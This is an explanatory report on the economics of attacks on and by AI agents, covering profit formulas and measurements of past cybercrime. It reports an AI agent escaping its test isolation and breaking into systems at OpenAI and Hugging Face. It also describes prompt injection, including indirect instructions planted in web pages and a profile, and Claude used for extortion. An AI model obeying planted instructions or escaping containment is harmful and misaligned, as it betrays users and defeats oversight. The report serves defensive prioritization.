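# Using attacker economics to prioritize defenses for AI agents

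## AI agents as targets and tools of profit-seeking crime

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, a mailbox or a payment wallet. With the right tools, it can book and pay for a flight as well as suggest one. People and companies now give agents work that involves money, passwords and confidential files. Criminals can try to profit by seizing control of someone else's agent, or by running their own agents to commit fraud, theft and extortion. Many such attacks are technically possible, but probably far fewer would earn an attacker more than they cost. Estimating an attacker's costs and returns is therefore one way to decide what to protect and test first.

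### What agents can do

Official usage in the United States is close to the definition above. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model its tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires a product to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside itself and cope with vague instructions. It documents 30 widely used general-purpose products that passed: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 systems for automating office work. Nearly all run on one of three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so an attack that works on one family may work on many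 products.

Attackers are interested in an agent's capabilities, meaning the things it is both able and permitted to do. For example, a model that can operate a bank's website can't move money until someone gives it a login. Eight capabilities are worth following because each gives a criminal something different.

| Capability | Ordinary use | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Booking travel, reordering stock, buying data | Money or goods |
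| Trading | Placing orders for shares or cryptocurrency | Assets, or trades at prices that favor the attacker |
| Running code | Writing and testing software, operating a computer | A foothold on the machine |
| Holding credentials | Logging in to accounts and online services | Passwords and access keys, to use or to sell |
| Using paid model time | Running the agent itself | AI access at the victim's expense |
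| Recommending products | Comparing goods, summarizing reviews | Customers for the attacker's own business |
| Reading private mail and files | Sorting a mailbox, searching company documents | Secrets, for sale or for extortion |
| Dealing with customers | Answering complaints, granting refunds | Customer records, undeserved refunds |

These capabilities are spreading at very different speeds. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracked 177,436 public tools built to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting tools to agents. Tools that change something in the outside world, rather than just read or analyze it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Even so, servers for software and IT work made up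 90% of downloads, while those for business, finance and customer service made up about 5%. Downloads are a rough proxy for use, since they don't show whether anyone used a tool and don't cover what companies build privately. But they suggest that far more agents work with code than with money.

The measured sums are still modest. Research that Visa funded with the data firm Artemis covered x402, a protocol that programs use to pay each other for things like data or computing time. It found that x402 carried about $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments from its launch in May 2025 to April 21, 2026, or roughly 14 cents per payment. (Visa's article gives the average as a fraction of a cent, which does not fit these totals.) Larger purchases that agents make for consumers, such as flights, mostly run over ordinary card networks and fall outside the count. No one has settled whether the user,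 the platform, the model's developer or the merchant bears the loss when a malicious instruction redirects an agent's spending.

### How an outsider takes control

Hijacking means making someone else's agent act for the attacker. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text whose author had no authority to give them.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the agent's user. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who persuades a customer-support chatbot to ignore its guidelines and retrieve confidential records from internal systems. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the agent, and instead plants instructions in a web page, email or document and waits for an agent to read them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case as involving a user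 with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack.

Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a harmless example by a software developer who was tired of automated messages from recruiters. The developer added a note to a LinkedIn profile telling any AI that scanned it to use the address "My Lord" and to write in the English of about the year 900. A recruiter's message then arrived in something like Old English. The recruiter was the user, the recruiter's messaging software was the agent, and the profile was the outside source. A criminal would use the same mechanism to give the agent different instructions.

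Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of words. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older problem in databases. Attackers used to type commands into web forms, and the database behind the form would execute them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

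Developers can still make prompt injection succeed much less often. They train models to rank a user's instructions above anything in retrieved content, mark outside content as data, and run detectors over it. Results vary widely with the model and the attacker's persistence. Chhabra and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers who adapted to eight defenses got past them 50% of the time. Newer models do far better. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. It also reports that in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

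These improvements are large but don't guarantee security. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers also keep looking for whatever works rather than choosing attacks at random. Researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities conjecture in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that persistent attackers will always find a way around defenses that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. They are extrapolating from a long run of broken defenses and offer no proof, but OpenAI has also conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

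The damage from a hijacked agent depends on its capabilities. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the agent has, and recommends that a model processing content from some party have no more privileges than that party. An agent would then lose access to the company's payment system while reading mail from strangers. An assistant that cannot act on its mail is less useful, so most owners will not apply the rule everywhere. They have to choose which capabilities to restrict, and the choice is easier if they know which ones attackers want.

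### From a hijacked agent to money

An attack can get through several stages and still earn nothing. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from the success of the attack, since a model may encounter the instruction and ignore it. A criminal also needs a cash-out, a way to turn what the attack yields into money they can keep. Someone who has stolen ten thousand passwords has no income until somebody buys them or uses them to empty an account.

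Few criminals do all of this alone. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's annual assessment of cybercrime, describes a business closer to an industry, with suppliers, contractors and customers. Its stages are roughly as follows.

- **Finding a weakness.** Some groups, such as the ransomware gang Cl0p, systematically exploit software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about. Others use flaws already public, on machines whose owners have not installed the fix.
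- **Selling tools.** Developers package malicious software for people who could not write it. Access to a 2025 version of the LockBit ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, cost a little over €400.
- **Gaining access.** Infostealers, programs that copy passwords and login sessions from infected computers, feed much of this stage. Initial access brokers specialize in entry to compromised systems and accounts, and eucrim, summarizing Europol's 2025 assessment, describes them as increasingly advertising it on criminal platforms.
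- **Stealing or extorting.** An "affiliate" rents the ransomware and attacks the victim. At Qilin, a dominant brand in 2025, affiliates kept 80–85% of each ransom and the operators took the rest.
- **Cashing out.** Money mules withdraw funds from cash machines. Mixing services pool many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and exchange desks turn it into cash. One such mixer, Cryptomixer, handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin between 2016 and its closure in November 2025.

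Other suppliers serve several stages. In October 2025, police arrested seven people who rented out phone numbers from some 40,000 SIM cards. Customers had used the numbers to open more than 49 million online accounts for fraud and other crimes.

Because of this division of labor, someone who hijacks an agent does not need to know how to launder money, provided that the hijack produces something the existing chain already handles. Passwords and cryptocurrency have buyers and established routes to cash. If an agent sends cryptocurrency to an attacker's wallet, only laundering remains. A hijacked mailbox might hold something far more valuable, but a person (or another agent) first has to find it, judge its worth, and either find a buyer or threaten the owner. A capability can therefore attract little criminal investment even if it is easy to abuse, at least until someone builds the missing stage.

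### Hijacked agents and criminal agents

Predicting who will hijack other people's agents takes different evidence from predicting who will run agents to attack. Hijackers want the permissions that victims have granted their agents, such as a spending limit, a login or access to private files, and an agent's owner and developer can reduce the exposure by changing those permissions. When attackers use agents to do their work, the victims may not use AI at all, and changing an agent's permissions does not protect those victims. NIST made the same distinction in its call for comment, which asked how to secure agents and excluded their misuse for cyberattacks.

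By late 2025, criminals were already using AI to carry out crimes. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron cite a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2025, in which an attacker used Claude to scout and enter networks, collect credentials, pick out the data worth stealing, decide how much to demand and write the extortion emails. The essay argues that agents can change crime without outperforming the best human hackers, because they cut the skill, cost and time that an ordinary criminal needs. Europol describes autonomous agents as a driver still in development in its chapter on fraud, but says in its outlook that criminals are already starting to use systems that can conduct entire criminal workflows. Its evidence comes mainly from investigations in 2025, so the fairest reading is probably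 that this use is early and growing.

The two predicted developments also affect each other. A criminal who steals access to a paid AI model can run attacking agents on the victim's account. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), a study of instructions aimed at AI systems on public web pages, predicts more hijacking attempts, partly because attackers have begun to automate their operations with agents, which lowers the cost of each attempt.

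Most attackers want money, so the profit motive is a useful guide both to attacks on AI agents and to attacks that use them. Europol finds that financial gain is the dominant motive for cyberattacks, though it mainly sees the crimes that police investigate. The profit motive also helps narrow down the likely attacks, which a list of technical weaknesses cannot do. Anthropic observes that every web page, embedded document and advertisement a browser agent encounters could carry a malicious instruction, and that an agent that obeys one can take many different actions. An attacker who wants income has to choose among these openings by weighing the likely proceeds against the cost of the attack and against what existing crimes already earn. Outsiders can study these choices through the prices, commissions and transfers they leave behind.

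Some attackers are not motivated by profit, and a defense budget based on profit alone would miss them. States want intelligence or disruption and will pay for attacks that no thief could afford, although they often use the same criminal market, where Europol describes state-linked groups as just more customers. Saboteurs want to cause damage. The pro-Russian network NoName057(16) flooded government and company websites with traffic until they failed, and resumed its attacks after police took down its servers in July 2025. Pranksters, like the developer with the LinkedIn profile, want amusement, but some of their pranks are more harmful than his. Google found web pages with instructions that would delete every file on the reader's machine if an AI assistant followed them, and judged that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or playing pranks.

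An attack can happen without a human attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal tests with some safeguards reduced, escaped their isolation and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not working for a criminal, so estimates of criminal profit would not have predicted the incident.

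## Economic models of how attackers choose targets

Researchers have built simple models of how profit-seeking criminals choose what to attack, mostly for older crimes such as spam and password theft. Nobody knows enough of the inputs to forecast how much criminals would earn from hijacking AI agents, but the models help identify which inputs matter and explain why a serious weakness can go unused for years.

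### A toy model and the break-even scale

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, start from a deliberately simple formula. An exploit is a working method of abusing a software flaw, and they estimate its value to a profit-seeking attacker as:

value = (profit per exploit × number of users affected) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

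An attacker can increase profit by taking more from each victim, reaching more victims, or developing the attack more cheaply. Ransomware succeeds because it is very profitable per victim, it works on almost any computer that stores data, and attackers can buy the tools ready-made. These factors also explain why attackers have preferred popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attacking the smaller program is rarely profitable.

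With AI agents, "profit per exploit" hides too much. An injected instruction may fail, a successful one may yield very little, and a bank may reverse the payment. Carlini and colleagues don't separate these possibilities, but it takes only a few more symbols to do so:

profit = N(p·v·c − m) − F

Here N is the number of agents the attack reaches, p is the attack success rate, and v is the value the attacker takes from each hijacked agent. The share of that value that survives cash-out, after reversed payments, seizures and launderers' fees, is c. The marginal cost m is what the attacker pays to reach one more agent, and the fixed cost F is what the attacker spends once on development. Setting profit to zero gives the break-even scale, the number of agents an attack must reach to repay its fixed cost:

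break-even scale = F / (p·v·c − m)

If p·v·c is smaller than m, every further agent adds to the loss and no scale is large enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal spends $20,000 developing an instruction to plant on web pages, plus one cent for each agent that reads it. The criminal could target either a shopping agent with a wallet or an agent that only drafts text. With the drafting agent, the best the criminal can do is slip in a link to a dubious shop and collect a commission.

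| | Agent with a wallet | Agent that drafts text |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Value taken (v) | $100 | $1 |
| Share surviving cash-out (c) | 50% | 90% |
| Marginal cost (m) | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Fixed cost (F) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected gain per agent reached (p·v·c − m) | $0.99 | $0.008 |
| Break-even scale | about 20,200 agents | 2.5 million agents |

The drafting agent would still be the worse target if it were ten times easier to hijack. With a success rate of 20%, the attack would have to reach about 118,000 drafting agents to break even. If the marginal cost rose from one cent to two, the attack on drafting agents would lose money at any scale, while the attack on wallets would hardly be affected.

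Because p, v and c multiply, a defender who cuts any one of them to a tenth raises the wallet attack's break-even scale from about 20,000 agents to about 222,000. An owner can do this with a $10 spending limit, even if the model remains just as easy to fool.

Fixed costs can also be close to zero. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of false news aimed at AI trading agents, estimates that a fake item costs under one cent to generate and that each extra victim adds no cost. At these costs an attack breaks even almost immediately, so profit depends on the size of the proceeds. The fake news causes about $16,000 of orders per agent, but the attacker earns only about $10 per agent by trading ahead of them. The paper treats the whole procedure as an upper bound on what defenders would face. Its cost estimate covers writing and posting the item, but trading ahead of the victims would also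 require capital and a brokerage account, which could lead investigators to the attacker.

An attacker who already has a profitable line of work will target agents only if doing so earns more. Suppose a phishing campaign, which tricks people into revealing their passwords, would earn the same criminal $15,000 over the same weeks. That $15,000 is the opportunity cost of attacking agents. The wallet attack now has to bring in $35,000 before it becomes the better choice, so it must reach about 35,400 agents rather than 20,200. Opportunity cost therefore adds to the fixed cost, and it adds more for criminals whose other work earns more.

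### Many cheap targets or a few rich ones

An attacker can spread a cheap attack over many victims or put a lot of work into a few. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research separates the two by how costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, doubling the number of people attacked adds very little cost. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, such as researching a company's finance director and writing a convincing message. In the formula, a scalable attack has a tiny m and can be worthwhile even when p·v·c is tiny, while a non-scalable attack has a large m and is worthwhile only against victims who will yield a lot.

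In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley argues that attacking people individually pays only if wealth is both concentrated in a few people and visible from outside. Fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth, so an attacker who needs victims with above-average wealth ignores nearly everyone. Adding a little personal detail to a mass attack can also be unprofitable. Lecture slides on Herley's paper, titled *Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (2010), give a case in which personalizing an attack could raise its yield 4.5 times, but would pay only if it added less than $0.00002 to the cost per user, which is too little to pay for any human work.

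The attacker also has to find the rich victims, and Herley calculates how hard this is in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to cover costs. The attacker then needs an observable sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile victims than among everyone else. Even after decades of research, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it.

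Carlini and colleagues argue that language models free attackers from choosing between attacking many targets and tailoring each attack. A model can search every message on a stolen laptop and identify what its owner would pay most to keep private, whereas ordinary ransomware locks the files and makes the same demand of everyone. A model can also look for easy flaws in thousands of obscure programs. If an attacker expects to make $1 per user, an exploit for a program with 10,000 users is unprofitable if it costs more than $10,000, but profitable if it costs $500. Mistakes matter less to criminals than to most users of AI, because an attacker whose model reports a nonexistent flaw in 10% of cases loses about 10% of the proceeds.

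By Herley's calculation, if attacks become a hundred times cheaper and the proceeds stay the same, the attacker in his example needs only one success in 2,000 attacks instead of one in 20. The sign used to identify good victims then has to be only 5 times more common among worthwhile victims than among others, rather than 500 times. A model that reads a mailbox might well find such a sign. Hijacked agents could cut the attacker's costs further, because the owner pays for the computing time an agent uses to search the owner's files.

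However, the argument does not fully account for cashing out. Carlini and colleagues assume a capable criminal group for whom time and money are interchangeable. Their experiments, which include a search of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, mainly show that models can find valuable material. Somebody still has to make the threat, collect the payment and launder it. Using models to read the material lowers m and may raise v, but barely changes c. In the case of stolen bank passwords, Herley thinks the scarce resource is money mules rather than passwords, because banks can reverse most transfers and each mule is useful only once or twice before the payments start to bounce.

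### Why most possible attacks never happen

Around 2011, roughly two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates of the share of users who lost control of an account each year were below 5%. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) sets out to explain why so few users lost accounts when so many had poor security habits. Security experts often say that a system is only as strong as its weakest link, but if attackers found and used everyone's weakest link, almost everyone would have been a victim.

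Their explanation is that someone who attacks large numbers of people has to make money on average. In their example, some people use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do this, and that an automatic search can find the dog's name for 1% of users and the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens about one account in a million. It is also so simple that other criminals will try it, and if 100 of them get into the same accounts, each can expect a hundredth of the money. If each account holds $100, an attacker earns an average of one ten-thousandth of a cent per user attacked, even though any one of these accounts looks like an easy $100. The account's owner escapes because too few other people have made the same mistake for the attack to be profitable.

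Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected gain in almost the same form as the profit formula above. They multiply the probability of success by the gain for each user attacked, add up the results, multiply the total by the chance that a bank or other service fails to stop the fraud, and subtract the cost of reaching everyone. The expected gain can be negative if the average success rate is too low, the average victim has too little worth taking, or rival attackers share the proceeds, which happens most with the easiest victims. It can also be negative if fraud detection catches most of the thefts, in which case the victim's own carelessness hardly matters.

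Attackers may not use a profitable attack if another one makes more money. For example, researchers had shown how to make a payment terminal accept a stolen European card without the right PIN, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to bother, because shops in Europe also accepted US cards, which lacked PIN protection. A criminal who steals an ordinary bank password can use it at any time or sell it, while one who takes over a live banking session has to be ready at the right moment and gets only one chance. An attack on agents has to beat such alternatives, which include stealing from people who don't use agents.

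The shorter formula can also be wrong because it multiplies averages instead of adding up users one by one. Suppose 90% of agents can spend $10 each and are hijacked in 5% of attacks, while the other 10% can spend $910 each and are never hijacked. The average spending power is $100 and the average success rate is 4.5%, so multiplying the averages gives an expected take of $4.50 per agent, when the actual figure is 45 cents. If owners guard their richest agents best, estimates from averages will make hijacking look much more profitable than it is.

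This comfort may carry over less well to agents, which are less varied than people. People in 2011 were partly protected because they made different mistakes. One used a dog's name as a password, and another used a birthday. Florêncio and Herley conclude that how common a bad practice is matters at least as much as how weak it is. Most agent products share a few underlying models, and every copy of a product is likely to have much the same weaknesses. An attack that works on one in a million people isn't worth launching, but one that works on 2% of the copies of a popular agent might be. Differences between owners' settings and permissions restore some of the variety.

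The argument covers strangers who attack consumers in bulk for money. Florêncio and Herley exclude attackers who target a particular victim, and a company whose agent can approve million-dollar invoices may well be worth targeting. An attacker who targets that company will look for the method with the best chance of success for its cost, so the old advice about the weakest link still applies there.

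### Attackers who avoid new work

Attackers choose when to change methods as well as which method to use. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe an attacker who already has an exploit that earns money. Its income declines as computer owners install fixes. The attacker can build another exploit at any time, but has to pay the whole development cost up front, while keeping the old one going costs almost nothing. In their model the attacker postpones the new exploit as long as

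C / (r·N) > [δ / (λ + δ)] × Δθ

where C is the cost of developing the new exploit, r is the revenue from each compromised computer and N is the number of target computers. Δθ is the extra share of those computers that the new exploit would open up, λ is the rate at which owners install fixes, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. If the new exploit works on exactly the same computers as the old one, Δθ is zero, and any development cost at all is a reason to wait. The authors therefore expected mass attackers to use one exploit per software version, to favor flaws that are easy to exploit, and to adopt new exploits slowly.

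They tested this on about two million attack records from the security company Symantec, covering more than a million computers for up to three years. The researchers couldn't observe attackers' decisions directly, so they paired attacks on similar computers and measured the time between them. A later attack became more likely to use a different flaw than the original one only after about 800 days. About 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. Attackers rarely used a second flaw in the same version of a program. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7, where the published code for one exploit was essentially the code for the other with the variable names changed, so the second took almost no work to build.

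This fits work aversion well, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Allodi and colleagues mention two: only a few people can write good exploits, and criminals have trouble finding suppliers. Their regressions explain at most 13% of the variation in the number of computers attacked, and the results for server software were mixed. The records contain only attacks that Symantec's products recognized, which probably makes old exploits look more dominant than they were.

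The model suggests that criminals who earn well from phishing or ransomware will be slow to switch to hijacking AI agents, even when they know it works. It also suggests that those who do switch will find one instruction that works on a popular product and reuse it until it fails, instead of trying every possible method. A defender who quickly blocks the instructions already in circulation might then stop much of the mass crime without solving prompt injection.

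Allodi and colleagues assume that the cost of maintaining an exploit is negligible, and warn that attackers might behave differently if it were not. This assumption fits agents badly, because the provider of a hosted model can replace it for every customer on the same day, whereas owners of ordinary computers may take months to install a fix. An instruction that worked on the old model may fail on the new one, and the attacker then has to pay at least part of the development cost again. Frequent updates would make each attack less profitable, but would also give attackers less reason to keep using an old one.

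### Does AI make switching cheap?

All of this depends on new attacks taking a lot of work to develop, and AI is greatly reducing that work. In the theory, as the work needed for a new exploit approaches zero, the work-averse attacker becomes the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security models, who may use any flaw at any time. The two Internet Explorer exploits show that attackers did behave more like this when the work was close to zero.

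In the August 2026 essay *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda argues that attempts are now so cheap that the number an attacker can afford matters more than the choice of target. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD over about 1,000 runs that together cost less than $20,000, or under $20 per attempt. Only a year earlier, Carlini and colleagues had written that models were not yet as good as human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. If each independent attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since agents can build on what earlier runs learned. But an attack usually has several steps, and repetition won't help if one of them is impossible for the model.

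Cheap attempts mostly lower F, however, which has a limited effect on the choice between targets. In the invented example, cutting the development cost from $20,000 to $200 lowers the break-even scale to about 200 agents for the wallet attack and 25,000 for the drafting attack. Both are now far easier to justify, but the wallet is still the better target by a factor of about 124. If the attacker could instead earn $15,000 from phishing, the same cut lowers the number of wallet agents needed to make switching worthwhile only from about 35,400 to 15,400, and nearly all of the remaining barrier is opportunity cost. AI can also write phishing emails, so phishing may become more profitable at the same time.

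Figures on software flaws give some idea of what attackers do in practice, though they cover ordinary software far more than agents. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites Rapid7 research showing that the median time between a flaw's publication and its entry in the US government's catalog of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Rapid7 attributes this to AI and automation, but the figures don't measure how many of the attackers used AI.

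*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a similar acceleration in the security company VulnCheck's broader catalog, where the median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025, even though the number of published flaws grew 45% in six months. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, attackers are known to have exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws.

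The large increase in newly discovered flaws has not yet produced a matching increase in attacks, roughly as one would expect if attackers already had enough usable flaws. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because defenders found many of the AI-discovered flaws and could often fix them before anyone else knew about them, and evidence of exploitation can take months or years to appear. Garrity also counts only flaws, so the total would not change if a criminal used AI to attack ten times as many victims through the same flaw.

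Attackers will probably still be reluctant to develop new attacks, but less so than before. The delays of two or three years in the Symantec records date from when people wrote exploits by hand, and it would be unwise to expect the same delays for agents. The value an attacker can reach and the difficulty of keeping the money should remain useful for longer in predicting which targets attackers choose, because cheaper development does not change either much.

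### Five criteria for judging a capability

The models suggest five things to ask about any capability that an owner might give an agent.

| Criterion | Where it enters the formula | What makes the capability more attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Value within reach | v | High spending limits, or data and access that somebody will buy |
| Ease and finality of cash-out | c | Payments that nobody can reverse, and buyers who already exist |
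| Number of similar agents | N, and F spread over more victims | A popular product with the same model and default settings everywhere |
| Ease of reaching them | p, m and part of F | Agents that read text from strangers and act without asking |
| Risk of getting caught | An extra cost | Anonymous payments and little monitoring |

The risk of getting caught needs its own term. One can multiply the chance of arrest by what the attacker would lose and subtract the result from the profit. This term probably grows with N because, as Herley points out, an attack that reaches millions is hard to hide. Such an attack alerts defenders and attracts competitors who copy it. An attacker may therefore stop well short of the largest possible scale.

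A defender should not simply add up a capability's scores on these criteria, because value, cash-out and success rate multiply. A very low figure for one can cancel high figures for the others. For example, a purchasing agent might be able to spend $50,000, read email from anyone, and run on a product that thousands of companies use. It could still be a poor target for a thief if the bank holds each payment to a new supplier until an employee confirms it by phone.

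## What measurements of earlier cybercrime show about cash-out

Nobody yet has good figures on how much of the proceeds from hijacked agents a criminal would keep. Older criminal businesses are better documented. Around 2010, researchers infiltrated several of them, bought their goods and followed the payments. They mostly found that criminals could reach victims very cheaply but had trouble turning that access into money.

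### What 350 million spam emails earned

Storm was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, and in 2008 it was sending huge amounts of spam. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured its sales by setting up eight infected machines, which Storm used as relays between its operators and the computers that sent the emails. The researchers changed the links in the instructions passing through these machines, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy, and another tried to spread Storm itself by offering a program for viewing an electronic greeting card.

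| | Pharmacy | Fake greeting card |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Visitors who tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy got one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million emails. The copied site showed an error at checkout, so the $2,731.88 total for the 28 orders assumes that every customer would have paid. Because their relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet, the researchers estimated that the whole campaign brought in roughly $7,000 a day. About half of that probably went to the company that ran the pharmacy.

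Commercial spammers charged just under $80 per million emails at the time, or about 0.008 cents each. The average email earned its sender an estimated 0.0004 cents, so a criminal who paid that rate would have lost nearly all the money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending their own spam.

About one in 12 visitors to the greeting-card site ran its program, but only one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy site tried to buy anything. Storm could therefore take over computers far more easily than sell pills. The two groups were different people responding to different emails, and the researchers warn strongly against applying these rates to other campaigns.

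### The banks behind the spam

Several of the same researchers then studied how spammers got paid. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and traced them to 45 sales programs for drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases. Card networks authorized 76 and completed payment for 56, and 49 of the products arrived.

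The payment records showed which bank had received the money for the seller. Only 13 banks appeared in them, and three of those served the programs behind more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. According to *Spam study in the New York Times* (2011), a university blog post, the newspaper's headline called credit cards a "choke point" for spam. A choke point is a step that many attacks share and few suppliers serve, so blocking it hurts many attackers at once.

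To be worth targeting, a step also has to be hard to replace. Spammers could buy web addresses for under $1 each and rent a server for as little as $30 a month, so they recovered quickly when defenders took either away. Opening a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, took days or weeks of checks. Middlemen offered faster accounts, but Levchenko and colleagues found none who could provide one in under five days. They also held back part of the seller's income as security.

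The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many programs still used the same banks, and most of the others had moved to banks already on the list. However, three large pharmacy programs moved to a new bank at about the same time, so sellers could find a replacement. The 95% figure also measures spam volume rather than sales, and it assumes that all the sites in a program used the same bank. The study is good evidence that card payments were the weakest point in the business, but it did not test the effect of blocking them.

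### Infected computers by the thousand

Criminals who wanted access to computers had no such shortage of suppliers. Under an arrangement called pay-per-install, customers pay a service to install their malware on a chosen number of machines. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install* (2011), Caballero, Grier and colleagues wrote software that imitated the programs four such services used to deliver customers' malware. In six months they collected more than a million downloads and found that the criminals behind 12 of the 20 most common malware families bought infections this way.

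The services charged $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the US and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia. Computerworld's *US and UK zombies demand top dollar* lists a price of $20 to $60 for the rest of Europe. A criminal who lost 10,000 American computers to a police raid could therefore replace them for at most $1,800.

These prices understate what an infected computer was worth, because a service could install several customers' programs on the same machine. Competition between services may also have kept prices close to the cost of infection. But an American computer cost only 10 to 18 cents, so access can't have been what held most criminals back. Prices were somewhat higher in commercial pay-per-install, a later and more respectable branch of the trade. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) found that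 makers of programs such as unwanted ad injectors paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation.

### Why stolen passwords were worth so little

Bank passwords seem much easier to turn into money than infected computers. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011; journal version 2012) gives the full reasoning behind Herley's view that money mules are scarcer than passwords. The argument starts from Regulation E, a US rule that limits a consumer's loss from a fraudulent electronic transfer to $50. Most banks refund the entire loss.

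Banks that refund stolen money must be able to reverse or trace almost any transfer that needs only a password. Otherwise, customers could move money out of their own accounts, report a theft and collect the refund, and no bank could afford to guarantee refunds.

Thieves get around this by passing the money through mules, many of whom believe they have a real job working from home. In the paper's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps a 10% commission and wires the rest to the thief.

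| | Before the bank discovers the fraud | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The bank can reverse the transfer to the mule but not the wire that the mule sent, so the thief has really stolen from the mule. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank takes the loss.

The Torpig botnet collected 8,310 bank passwords in ten days. Because most money mules could make only one transfer, its operators would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to use every password stolen at that rate. The network equipment maker Cisco estimated that stolen credentials might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to 1. *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) identified mule recruitment as the true bottleneck.

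Prices also suggest that cashing out is hard. Florêncio and Herley cite an offer to sell credentials for accounts containing $10 million for $500. Nobody would sell them so cheaply if emptying the accounts were easy. But these are only asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley knew of no published case in which anyone had seen such a sale completed.

The paper also lists five thefts from small organizations, which Regulation E doesn't protect. Banks blocked or reversed about $4.0 million of the $5.0 million taken, leaving the thieves roughly 20% before any commission to mules, so c in the profit formula would be about 0.2. The five cases come from one journalist's reporting and may not be typical. The paper's wider argument covers only US consumer accounts, and the paper also suggests that fraud detection by banks could be the real bottleneck.

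### When cheaper break-ins lead to more theft

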